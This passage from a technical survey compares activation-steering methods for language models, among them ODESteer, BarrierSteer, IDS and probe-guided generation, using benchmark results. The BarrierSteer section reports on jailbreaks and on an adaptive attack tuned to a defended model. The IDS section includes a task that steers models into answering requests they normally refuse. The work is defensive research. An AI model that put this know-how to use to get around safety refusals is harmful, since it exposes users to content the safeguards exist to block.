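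Ghasemi and colleagues had a reason to favor ORBIT, but not to favor CAA over K-Steering. Still, they may not have found good settings for K-Steering. On Qwen, its tone scores and coherence are almost identical to the unsteered model's, so their search probably settled on a strength too low to have any effect. They suggest that the models' instruction training counteracts K-Steering for certain traits, but this would not explain why a casual or concise tone was so hard to produce.

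Both studies tested Llama 3.2 3B on ToneBank. K-Steering scored higher when a classifier evaluated the activations, but CAA scored higher when a judge evaluated the text. The evidence that K-Steering controls text better than a simple vector is therefore weak.

### ODESteer: products of activation entries

Zhao and colleagues' method, ODESteer, uses logistic regression instead of a neural network. A linear probe uses logistic regression too, but ODESteer also gives it products of pairs of activation entries. In the four-point example, the product a₁ · a₂ separates two classes that no linear probe can separate.

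An activation with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million such products. ODESteer therefore scales the activation to length one and uses a random compression method, polynomial count sketch, to summarise it in 8,000 features φ(a). Logistic regression then learns the weights of the score:

h(a) = w · φ(a) + b

This score estimates the log-density ratio described in the previous section. Because of the products, its gradient changes with the activation. ODESteer normalises the gradient, as PPLM does for sentiment, and follows it in ten steps of equal length:

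a ← a + (T / 10) · ∇h(a) / ‖∇h(a)‖

T is the steering strength and equals the total length of the path.

Zhao and colleagues tested truthfulness on TruthfulQA and toxicity on 500 toxic prompts. For toxicity, the logistic regression learned from 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. Every method edited the same layer, which the researchers chose because CAA did best there on TruthfulQA. "ITI" in this comparison means adding a linear probe's weights to the residual stream, not editing 48 selected attention heads as in the original method. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

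| Method | Truthful × informative (%) | Toxicity | Perplexity | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 45.0 | 0.226 | 19.1 | 114.8 |
| CAA | 51.7 | 0.203 | 18.6 | 114.6 |
| ITI | 54.4 | 0.185 | 19.1 | 114.8 |
| RE-Control | 47.0 | 0.164 | 19.5 | 99.9 |
| ODESteer, one step | 62.1 | 0.123 | – | – |
| ODESteer, ten steps | 63.2 | 0.116 | 21.0 | 106.8 |

ODESteer halved toxicity and raised the truthfulness score by 18 points, twice as much as ITI did. Generation was only 7 percent slower. The share of informative answers fell from 97.4 to 94.4 percent. RE-Control did better than both fixed vectors on toxicity but worse on truthfulness, so recomputing the gradient does not guarantee better control.

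Perplexity on the toxicity test rose by about 10 percent. Some increase is natural when a text turns away from a toxic prompt. With Falcon, for example, the steered continuation of a prompt about punching a film character included "And then I want to talk about the movie instead," which is fluent but hard to predict. Dist-2 hardly changed, so the text didn't become more repetitive. Independent tests, which the next section covers, give a better idea of how much ODESteer reduces fluency.

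Most of ODESteer's improvement over ITI comes from its nonlinear features. ITI and one-step ODESteer both use logistic regression and steer in a single step, but ODESteer's features are nonlinear. On TruthfulQA, this difference accounts for 7.7 of the 8.8 points that separate ITI from the full method. Taking ten steps instead of one adds the remaining 1.1 points, not much more than the variation between runs. For toxicity, the nonlinear features account for about 90 percent of the improvement over ITI. The results follow the same pattern on Falcon and Mistral.

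More steps would not have helped much either, since the score levelled off as Zhao and colleagues raised the number to 20. The Runge–Kutta method, which follows the curve more accurately, raised the score only from 63.2 to 63.3 percent. Giving different activations different pushes mattered much more than updating the direction along the way.

### Steering vector fields

A vector field assigns a direction to every point in a space. A fixed steering vector is the simplest case, with the same direction everywhere. Li, Li and Huang (2026) argue in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models* that this uniformity explains why some concepts are hard to steer and why a vector that helps on average can backfire on particular inputs, as Tan and colleagues observed.

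In Steering Vector Fields, Li, Li and Huang learn a differentiable score for a concept and follow its gradient at each activation, much as K-Steering and ODESteer do. Their method also coordinates edits across layers by aligning the layers in a shared concept space. K-Steering can apply a classifier trained at one layer to all the others, but the same direction may mean different things at different layers. Li, Li and Huang report stronger and more reliable control on several models and tasks, and they also designed the method for long texts and multiple properties.

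### BarrierSteer: intervening only when a limit is crossed

Safety calls for a different kind of score, because a chatbot only needs to stay within a limit, not become ever safer. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a network b(h) that is positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. Control theorists call such a function a barrier. The paper's method, BarrierSteer, does not change an activation while b(h) is positive.

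The barrier is a five-layer network trained on activations from safe and unsafe responses. Each token gets the label of its whole response, so even harmless words in an unsafe response count as unsafe examples.

When an activation h crosses the limit, BarrierSteer compares it with the previous token's activation, h_prev, and makes the smallest edit that meets a condition on how the score changes. For one barrier with gradient g = ∇b(h), the edit is:

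h′ = h + (c / ‖g‖²) · g, where c = max(0, −g · (h − h_prev) − α · b(h))

Suppose the barrier is linear, the score has dropped from 0.5 at the previous token to −2, and α is 0.01. Then c is 2.5 + 0.02, and the edit raises the score to 0.52. If the previous score had been −1, the edit would raise the score only to −0.98, which is still unsafe. With α this low, BarrierSteer mainly reverses the latest drop in the score, and a text that is already unsafe recovers slowly. GCAV's formula would move the activation to its target at once.

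BarrierSteer can also combine barriers for different kinds of harm. It uses a smooth version of their minimum, so the most violated barrier has the most influence on the gradient.

Tran and colleagues trained the barriers on nine kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules. They tested the same nine kinds on new harmful requests, and added an adaptive attack that adjusts its prompts to the defended model. The closest competitor, SaP, learns linear limits and searches for a nearby safe activation by gradient descent. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

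| Model | Unsteered | Difference in means | SaP | BarrierSteer | Adaptive, unsteered | Adaptive, BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5 | 19.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2 | 51.3 | 23.9 | 0.8 | 74.0 | 19.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 72.0 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 2 1.5B | 23.9 | 19.1 | 5.4 | 0.7 | 62.0 | 24.8 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all attacks of the familiar kinds. The adaptive attack, which is a harder and more realistic test because real attackers can change their methods, still succeeded about half the time on Gemma. That result varied greatly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

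The side effects were mostly small, though the tests didn't measure fluency. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.6 to 4 points, and MMLU scores fell by at most 1.7 points. However, Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 24.9 to 13.0 percent. BarrierSteer's edits themselves may not be the cause, because accuracy was also 13.0 percent at a tenth of the strength, and SaP and the difference in means lowered it to about the same level.

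Higher strengths gave better protection on Qwen but made the model much less useful. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8 to 2.7 percent. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 29 to 77 percent and lowered the MMLU score from 55.7 to 37.8.

BarrierSteer computes its edit directly instead of searching for it, and takes 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP with 100 gradient steps.

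Tran and colleagues also tried using the barrier only to decide when to add a fixed vector. This worked much less well than BarrierSteer, so knowing when to intervene is not enough. In another experiment, they trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them to steer Qwen. The share of harmful responses fell from 22.8 to 0.9 percent, or to 2.9 percent with linear probes in place of the neural networks. The gradient of each linear probe is a fixed vector, so most of the improvement in this test came from choosing which vectors to add and how strongly, rather than from the nonlinear networks.

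## Control against fluency in head-to-head tests

Most of the evidence for K-Steering, ODESteer and similar methods comes from the researchers who designed them. Two benchmarks compare many methods using the same models, prompts and judge. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found in *AxBench* that an ordinary prompt steered better than any vector. Yang and colleagues measured a wider range of side effects in SteerScope and found that no activation method beat prompting on both control and side effects. Neither benchmark includes PPLM, and only SteerScope includes a method that recomputes its gradient at every activation.

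### Why one setting is not enough

Steering strengths from different methods aren't comparable. ITI measures strength in standard deviations of an activation, while ODESteer measures it as the length of a path. On SteerScope's smaller model, the best strength was 0.8 for the difference in means and 140 for ODESteer.

Comparing each method at a single setting can also mislead, because most methods can trade fluency for control. Suppose method A scores 0.5 for control and 1.9 for fluency, and method B scores 1.2 for both. B might be the better method, or it might just have been applied more strongly. If A scores 1.2 for control and 1.5 for fluency at double the strength, A is better at that level of control.

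Researchers therefore need to vary the steering strength and plot control against damage to fluency. One method is clearly better than another if it does less damage at every level of control. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much control the user needs. A prompt usually has no adjustable strength, so it appears as a single point. A steering method is clearly better than a prompt only if some point on the method's curve has both more control and less damage.

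Results tend to follow a similar pattern as steering strength increases. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that stronger steering of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model generally made the concept more evident, but past a certain strength the answers became less relevant and less fluent, so the best overall score came at a moderate strength. In AxBench, relevance fell steadily with strength for every method. At the earlier layers, the concept score eventually fell too, presumably because the text had become too incoherent to express anything.

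There is still no standard way to choose steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which develops a theory of its effects, describes current practice as ad hoc tuning.

### Prompts and vectors on 500 concepts

AxBench tests whether a method can work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from a published list of labels for sparse-autoencoder features. They tested two layers in each of two instruction-trained Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

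The methods had 144 training examples for each concept, half of them positive. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive responses, and Gemma wrote the negative ones in response to other instructions. The two groups therefore also differ in author and subject, and a difference in means may capture some of those differences.

For steering, each model answered ten instructions per concept at 14 strengths. The researchers chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and evaluated it on the other five. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers with the scoring that Yang and colleagues later adopted. With C for the concept score, I for relevance to the instruction and F for fluency, the harmonic mean is:

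overall = 3 / ( 1/C + 1/I + 1/F )

An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, whichever score is the 1. The overall score therefore doesn't show whether a method failed at control or at fluency.

The next table gives averages over the two layers. Detection is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above one without it. LoRA fine-tunes the model through small additions to its weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to make the positive responses more likely.

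| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The linear probe matched the difference in means at detecting concepts but steered less than half as well. This is further evidence that an accurate classifier can give a poor steering direction.

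The low averages mean that most answers scored zero overall. An answer gets at least 1 overall unless any of its three scores is zero, so an average of 0.24 means that at least 76 percent of the answers steered with the difference in means scored zero. For the linear probe, the figure is at least 90 percent.

Prompting improved greatly with the larger model, while the two fixed directions hardly changed. The prompts, which another language model wrote for each concept, rely on the prompted model following instructions, and the larger model does that better. The task also suits prompting, because "mention this concept in your answer" is an instruction.

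The ranking of the other methods depends partly on how carefully the researchers set them up. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose and name the sparse-autoencoder features and came close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark.

### Side effects beyond fluency

Yang and colleagues kept AxBench's concepts, models and judge but tested 23 methods on 15 metrics. One metric measures how clearly the concept appears. Eleven measure side effects:

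- **Language:** fluency and relevance to the instruction
- **Abilities:** general knowledge, language understanding, mathematics and following precise instructions
- **Safety and reliability:** truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, success of jailbreaks, and refusals of harmless requests

The remaining three cover transfer to other languages and dependence on the training data. The costlier tests used 50 of the 500 concepts.

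Each side-effect metric is the change from the unsteered model, divided by the metric's range. The composite is the unweighted average of the eleven, so 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of a tenth of their range.

On both models, any activation-steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had worse composite side effects. A-PSR, which trains a steering direction and a variable strength at every layer to imitate the effect of a prompt, came closest to prompting's balance between concept strength and side effects. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the 2B model and 1.30 on the 9B model, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12.

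This result means only that no steering method was better than prompting at both expressing the concept and limiting damage to the text. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly than prompting, so it may still be the better choice for a user who accepts the extra damage.

The composite arbitrarily gives fluency the same weight as, for example, refusals of harmless requests, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In 99.8 percent of the sets on the 2B model and 99.9 percent on the 9B model, no competitor beat prompting on both control and side effects. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few metrics, the shares were still 89 and 92 percent.

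Another experiment shows the individual scores for 50 concepts, with 20 English instructions for each. Each method used the strength that gave it the best overall score in the main test. Gains and losses are changes from the unsteered model's scores on the scale from 0 to 2. The random direction is a difference in means computed after shuffling the labels.

| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Fluency loss, 2B | Concept gain, 9B | Relevance loss, 9B | Fluency loss, 9B |
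|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 | 1.084 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 | 1.410 | 0.198 | 0.104 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.028 | 0.819 | 0.187 | 0.105 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 | 1.241 | 0.910 | 0.218 |
| Difference in means | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.457 | 0.379 | 0.138 |
| Linear probe | 0.108 | 0.115 | 0.117 | 0.234 | 0.149 | 0.159 |
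| ODESteer, one step | 0.058 | 0.196 | 0.325 | 0.108 | 0.217 | 0.351 |
| ODESteer, ten steps | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.169 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.180 |
| Random direction | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.034 | 0.016 | 0.026 |

On the 2B model, prompting raised the concept score three times as much as steering with the difference in means, and reduced fluency about a twentieth as much. Steering with the difference in means lost 0.83 points of fluency for each concept point gained, while prompting lost 0.015.

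Methods trained on what the model writes (A-PSR, LoRA and ReFT-r1) generally did better than those that only learn to separate two groups of activations (the difference in means, the linear probe and ODESteer). But training on the output didn't guarantee success. SSV, a vector trained to make the positive responses more likely, gained 0.706 points on the 2B model, with a fluency loss of 0.348, and only 0.193 points on the 9B model.

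The simpler methods' one advantage is that they need little data. Difference in means kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples, whereas A-PSR and ReFT-r1 needed many more.

Side effects also grew when methods trained on the usual examples were tested with instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. For the difference in means on the 2B model, the concept gain stayed at 0.31, but the fluency loss more than doubled, to 0.58. The fluency loss from prompting barely changed. A steering strength that is safe for one kind of input may therefore be too high for another.

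Weak steering with some vectors slightly raised the 2B model's score on general knowledge, an ability unrelated to the steered concept. Reversing the vector removed the improvement or turned it into a loss. Yang and colleagues conclude that the concept and the ability overlap inside the model, because the direction wouldn't matter if small disturbances in general caused the effect.

### Why ODESteer did so poorly

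SteerScope's main table of these results omits methods whose overall score rose by less than 0.1. The figures for both versions of ODESteer, and for the linear probe on the 2B model, therefore appear only in the appendix. Ten-step ODESteer clearly reduced fluency but raised the concept score by less than 0.05 on either model, hardly more than the random direction did on the 9B model. But in Zhao and colleagues' own tests, ODESteer halved toxicity and beat the fixed vectors on truthfulness.

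A different outside test supports part of the original result. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) compared methods for reducing toxicity, including on the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2:

| Method | Toxic (%) | Perplexity | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.40 | 8.9 | 33.6 |
| ActAdd | 1.36 | 23.3 | 24.2 |
| ITI | 0.56 | 11.7 | 29.2 |
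| ODESteer | 0.36 | 12.7 | 27.8 |

ODESteer nearly eliminated toxic text, but its lead over ITI is about the size of the measurement error. Perplexity rose by 43 percent, far more than the 10 percent in Zhao and colleagues' test on a larger Llama model. The general-knowledge score fell most of the way to 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four answers. Small models are probably easier to damage, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

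ODESteer can suppress toxicity but had almost no effect with SteerScope's concepts, probably partly because the concepts differ in kind. Toxicity and truthfulness are broad properties, and the model already writes both toxic and harmless text. SteerScope's concepts are often narrow, and the model has to bring them into answers where they don't belong. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* also found smaller and less consistent gains for specific targets than for general ones. However, steering with the difference in means worked much better on the same concepts, so the kind of concept can't be the whole explanation.

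The amount of data may explain more. Zhao and colleagues trained their toxicity classifier on 10,000 comments, whereas SteerScope supplied 144 responses per concept. ODESteer's classifier has 8,000 features, so with so few responses, many different boundaries would separate the two classes, and their gradients could point in very different directions. Averages are much less sensitive to this. When Yang and colleagues cut the training data to 24 responses, ODESteer's overall score didn't rise on the 2B model and rose by only 0.01 on the 9B model.

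The choice of layer is a weaker explanation. SteerScope steers layer 20 in both models, while Zhao and colleagues chose a layer where simple vectors worked well. In the 2B model, layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through, and AxBench's difference in means worked considerably better at layer 10. But ODESteer did just as badly in the 9B model, where layer 20 is near the middle.

Poor tuning of the strength is also unlikely to explain ODESteer's performance. Yang and colleagues tried 14 strengths, and the best was well inside the range on both models. But they used one strength for all concepts and kept the number of features and steps that Zhao and colleagues had used. The linear probe might have done better with a higher strength on the 9B model, where its best strength was the highest one tested.

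The judge is also unlikely to explain the gap, because its three-point scale would miss a faint trace of a concept whichever method produced it. The most plausible remaining causes are narrow concepts and scarce data, and SteerScope's experiments don't separate their effects.

The benchmark also includes only one method that recomputes a classifier's gradient during generation, ODESteer, so it isn't evidence against gradients in general. K-Steering or Steering Vector Fields might behave differently.

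### Invented facts in summaries

A well-written falsehood can still get a good fluency score. Summaries are useful for testing steering because a reader can check them against the original text. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used the difference in means from 100 pairs of texts per property and tested 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

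Steering reliably changed the topic, sentiment and reading level of the summaries. At strengths above about 2, the models began to invent facts that fitted the desired property, such as happy events that the article didn't mention. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the property. Steering sentiment led to more invented facts than steering reading level did, probably because a writer can simplify a sentence without changing what happened. The researchers found the invented facts by reading examples, so it is unclear how common these errors were.

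Toxicity was much harder to produce. The safety-trained models wrote ordinary summaries until the steering strength reached about 2, and then often broke down into loops of toxic words. Larger models generally tolerated stronger steering.

Unlike in AxBench, steering gave stronger control than prompting on small models. For news summaries by the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was:

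| Setting | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | −0.08 |
| Prompt asking for optimism | 0.27 |
| Vector, strength 1 | 0.20 |
| Vector, strength 2 | 0.79 |

The vector outperformed the prompt only at the higher strength, close to where text quality began to decline. On larger models, the two were about equally effective, and prompting barely affected text quality.

The different tasks may explain the disagreement with AxBench. Sentiment runs through a whole text, so a vector that acts on every token suits it well. An unrelated concept has to appear at a suitable point, which is easier to achieve with an instruction. But prompting isn't always better, even for specific targets. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model toward seven types of question, and steering matched the intended type better than instructions did in most cases. The steered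 text also became less fluent at high strengths.

Braun and colleagues got the best balance between control and fluency by combining a prompt with moderate steering. With a suitable prompt, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached a sentiment of about ±0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, compared with about 1.5 without the prompt. Most of the combination's benefit seems to come from allowing weaker steering. At high strengths, the combination damaged the text more than steering alone did.

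### Limiting the push

If strong steering does harm by moving activations outside their usual range, a method could stop steering at the edge of that range. Braun and colleagues tried a simple version of this, skipping the steering vector at any token whose activation already lay further along the steering direction than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened control.

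Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, calculate a separate strength for each token and layer. Their method, IDS, uses the difference in means v as its direction and records how the activations of positive examples are distributed. It then chooses the largest strength α that keeps the steered activation within this distribution:

d(h + α · v) ≤ ε

Here d is the Mahalanobis distance from the average positive example, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where positive examples vary little. The limit ε is the distance within which 95 percent of the positive examples lie. This distance is unreliable in thousands of dimensions, so IDS first reduces the activations to a few principal components that keep about 40 percent of the variance.

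Squaring both sides gives a quadratic inequality in α, so IDS can calculate the answer directly. Suppose that, after rescaling, the average positive example is at (0, 0), ε is 2, v is (1, 0) and the current activation is (−5, 1). The condition becomes:

(−5 + α)² + 1² ≤ 2²

The largest solution is α = 5 + √3 ≈ 6.7. If the activation were (−5, 3) instead, no strength would bring it within a distance of 2, so IDS would use α = 5, which brings it as close as possible.

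IDS makes the largest edit that stays within the limit, unlike GCAV, which makes the smallest edit that reaches its target. IDS therefore usually steers even an activation that already resembles the positive examples. If an activation has gone too far along v, IDS moves it back.

Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with CAA at strengths of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, which, like GCAV, pushes until a linear score reaches a threshold. All three methods used the difference in means as their direction. The next table averages results over six models and three tasks with free-form answers. Control is the share of previously unsuccessful answers that steering corrected, and it is negative if steering made the results worse.

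| Method | Control | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| CAA, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| CAA, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| IDS | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

IDS had by far the most control, with somewhat higher perplexity than CAA. MERA produced gibberish on one task, which was to make models answer requests they would normally refuse. Its perplexity there was 27.5 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compared with 5.4 for IDS. Setting a target for the classifier's score doesn't prevent an excessive push, particularly when the method repeats the push at every layer and token. However, Vogels and colleagues calibrated MERA's threshold on spam messages and reused it for all tasks, which may have put MERA at a disadvantage.

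The comparison with CAA covers only two fixed strengths, so it doesn't show a full curve of control against fluency. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, IDS steered 1.5 to 4 times as strongly on average as CAA at strength 1, so some of its extra control may come from steering harder. But raising CAA's strength to 1.5 lowered its average control. On the refusal task, CAA at strength 1 did about as well as IDS on several models and had lower perplexity on most of them. Adapting the strength therefore helped mainly on the other two tasks.

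### Choosing sentences instead of changing activations

Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, apply reranking to one sentence at a time. Their method, Future Probe Controlled Generation, works as follows:

1. The unmodified model writes ten candidates for the next sentence.
2. The model reads each candidate, and a small network uses one layer's activation to estimate how likely the finished answer is to show a given behaviour.
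3. The method keeps the candidate with the highest estimate, or the lowest if the aim is to avoid the behaviour.
4. It repeats these steps until the answer is complete.

Like FUDGE's classifier, this probe predicts how an unfinished text will turn out. To train it, the researchers stopped reasoning models after each sentence, let them finish the answer at least ten times, and counted how often the behaviour appeared. In most cases, linear probes trained on these counts predicted the more likely outcome, with accuracies from 64 to 91 percent.

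Probes trained only on finished answers made much worse predictions, especially early in the reasoning. Steering vectors usually come from finished answers too, so they may represent what a text already contains instead of what the model is about to do. The study didn't test steering along the gradient of the new probes, so it is unclear whether better predictions would also give a better steering direction.

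The main comparison used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Kortukov and colleagues steered six behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, both up and down. For difference-in-means steering, they chose the strongest setting that broke the required answer format in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Difference-in-means steering raised perplexity in 9 of the 12 tests, compared with 1 for probe-guided generation. The two methods gave similar control. For example, probe-guided generation could lower the share of answers that preferred an immediate reward from 46 percent to 5 percent, or raise it to 89 percent.

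This advantage is expected because every sentence comes from the unmodified model. Choosing among sentences can still cause problems. When the researchers steered the same model toward sycophancy, 15 percent of answers had the wrong format. They tried only six nonzero strengths for the vector, in steps of 0.5, and a finer search might have found less damaging ones.

Results on other models were mixed. On Qwen 3 14B, probe-guided generation again gave similar control with less damage. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the vector controlled three behaviours more strongly but broke almost all answers for the other three. On QwQ 32B, the vector was usually stronger, but it failed completely on one behaviour that probe-guided generation could change.

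This method takes more computation because the model writes about ten times as much text as it keeps. But even two candidates per sentence had a noticeable effect, so users can reduce the computation by generating fewer candidates.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the main families of methods. A pass is one run of the large language model, and the counts exclude any smaller networks. The PPLM count assumes a trained classifier and ten updates.

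| Family | What is trained | What is edited | Passes per token | Fluency safeguard | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Nothing | The prompt | 1 | The model itself is unchanged | Weak control of small models |
| Reranking | A classifier for finished texts | Nothing | 1 per candidate | All candidates come from the unmodified model | No candidate has the property |
| PPLM | A small classifier, or none with a word list | The key-value cache | 22 forward, 10 backward | Divergence penalty, fusion and a repetition filter | Repetition |
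| Weighted decoding | A classifier for unfinished texts, or small language models | Next-token probabilities | 1 | Limits on which tokens can gain probability | Words that don't fit the context |
| Whole-text sampling | A classifier that reads word vectors, or none | All positions of a draft | Up to thousands for each draft | A fluency term in the energy | Slow generation and repetitive endings |
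| Fixed steering vector | Usually nothing, only averages | The residual stream or attention heads | 1 | Only a careful choice of strength | Repetition, false facts or the opposite effect |
| Vector with adaptive strength | A linear probe, or a model of typical activations | The residual stream | 1 | A target score or a limit on distance | A poor direction, or a target that is too strong |
| Recomputed gradient | A nonlinear classifier or value network | Activations at one or more layers | 1 | Few, small steps, or edits only past a limit | High classifier scores without the desired text |
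| Probe-guided generation | A probe that predicts the finished answer | Nothing | About 10, plus scoring | Every sentence comes from the unmodified model | High cost, and no suitable candidate |
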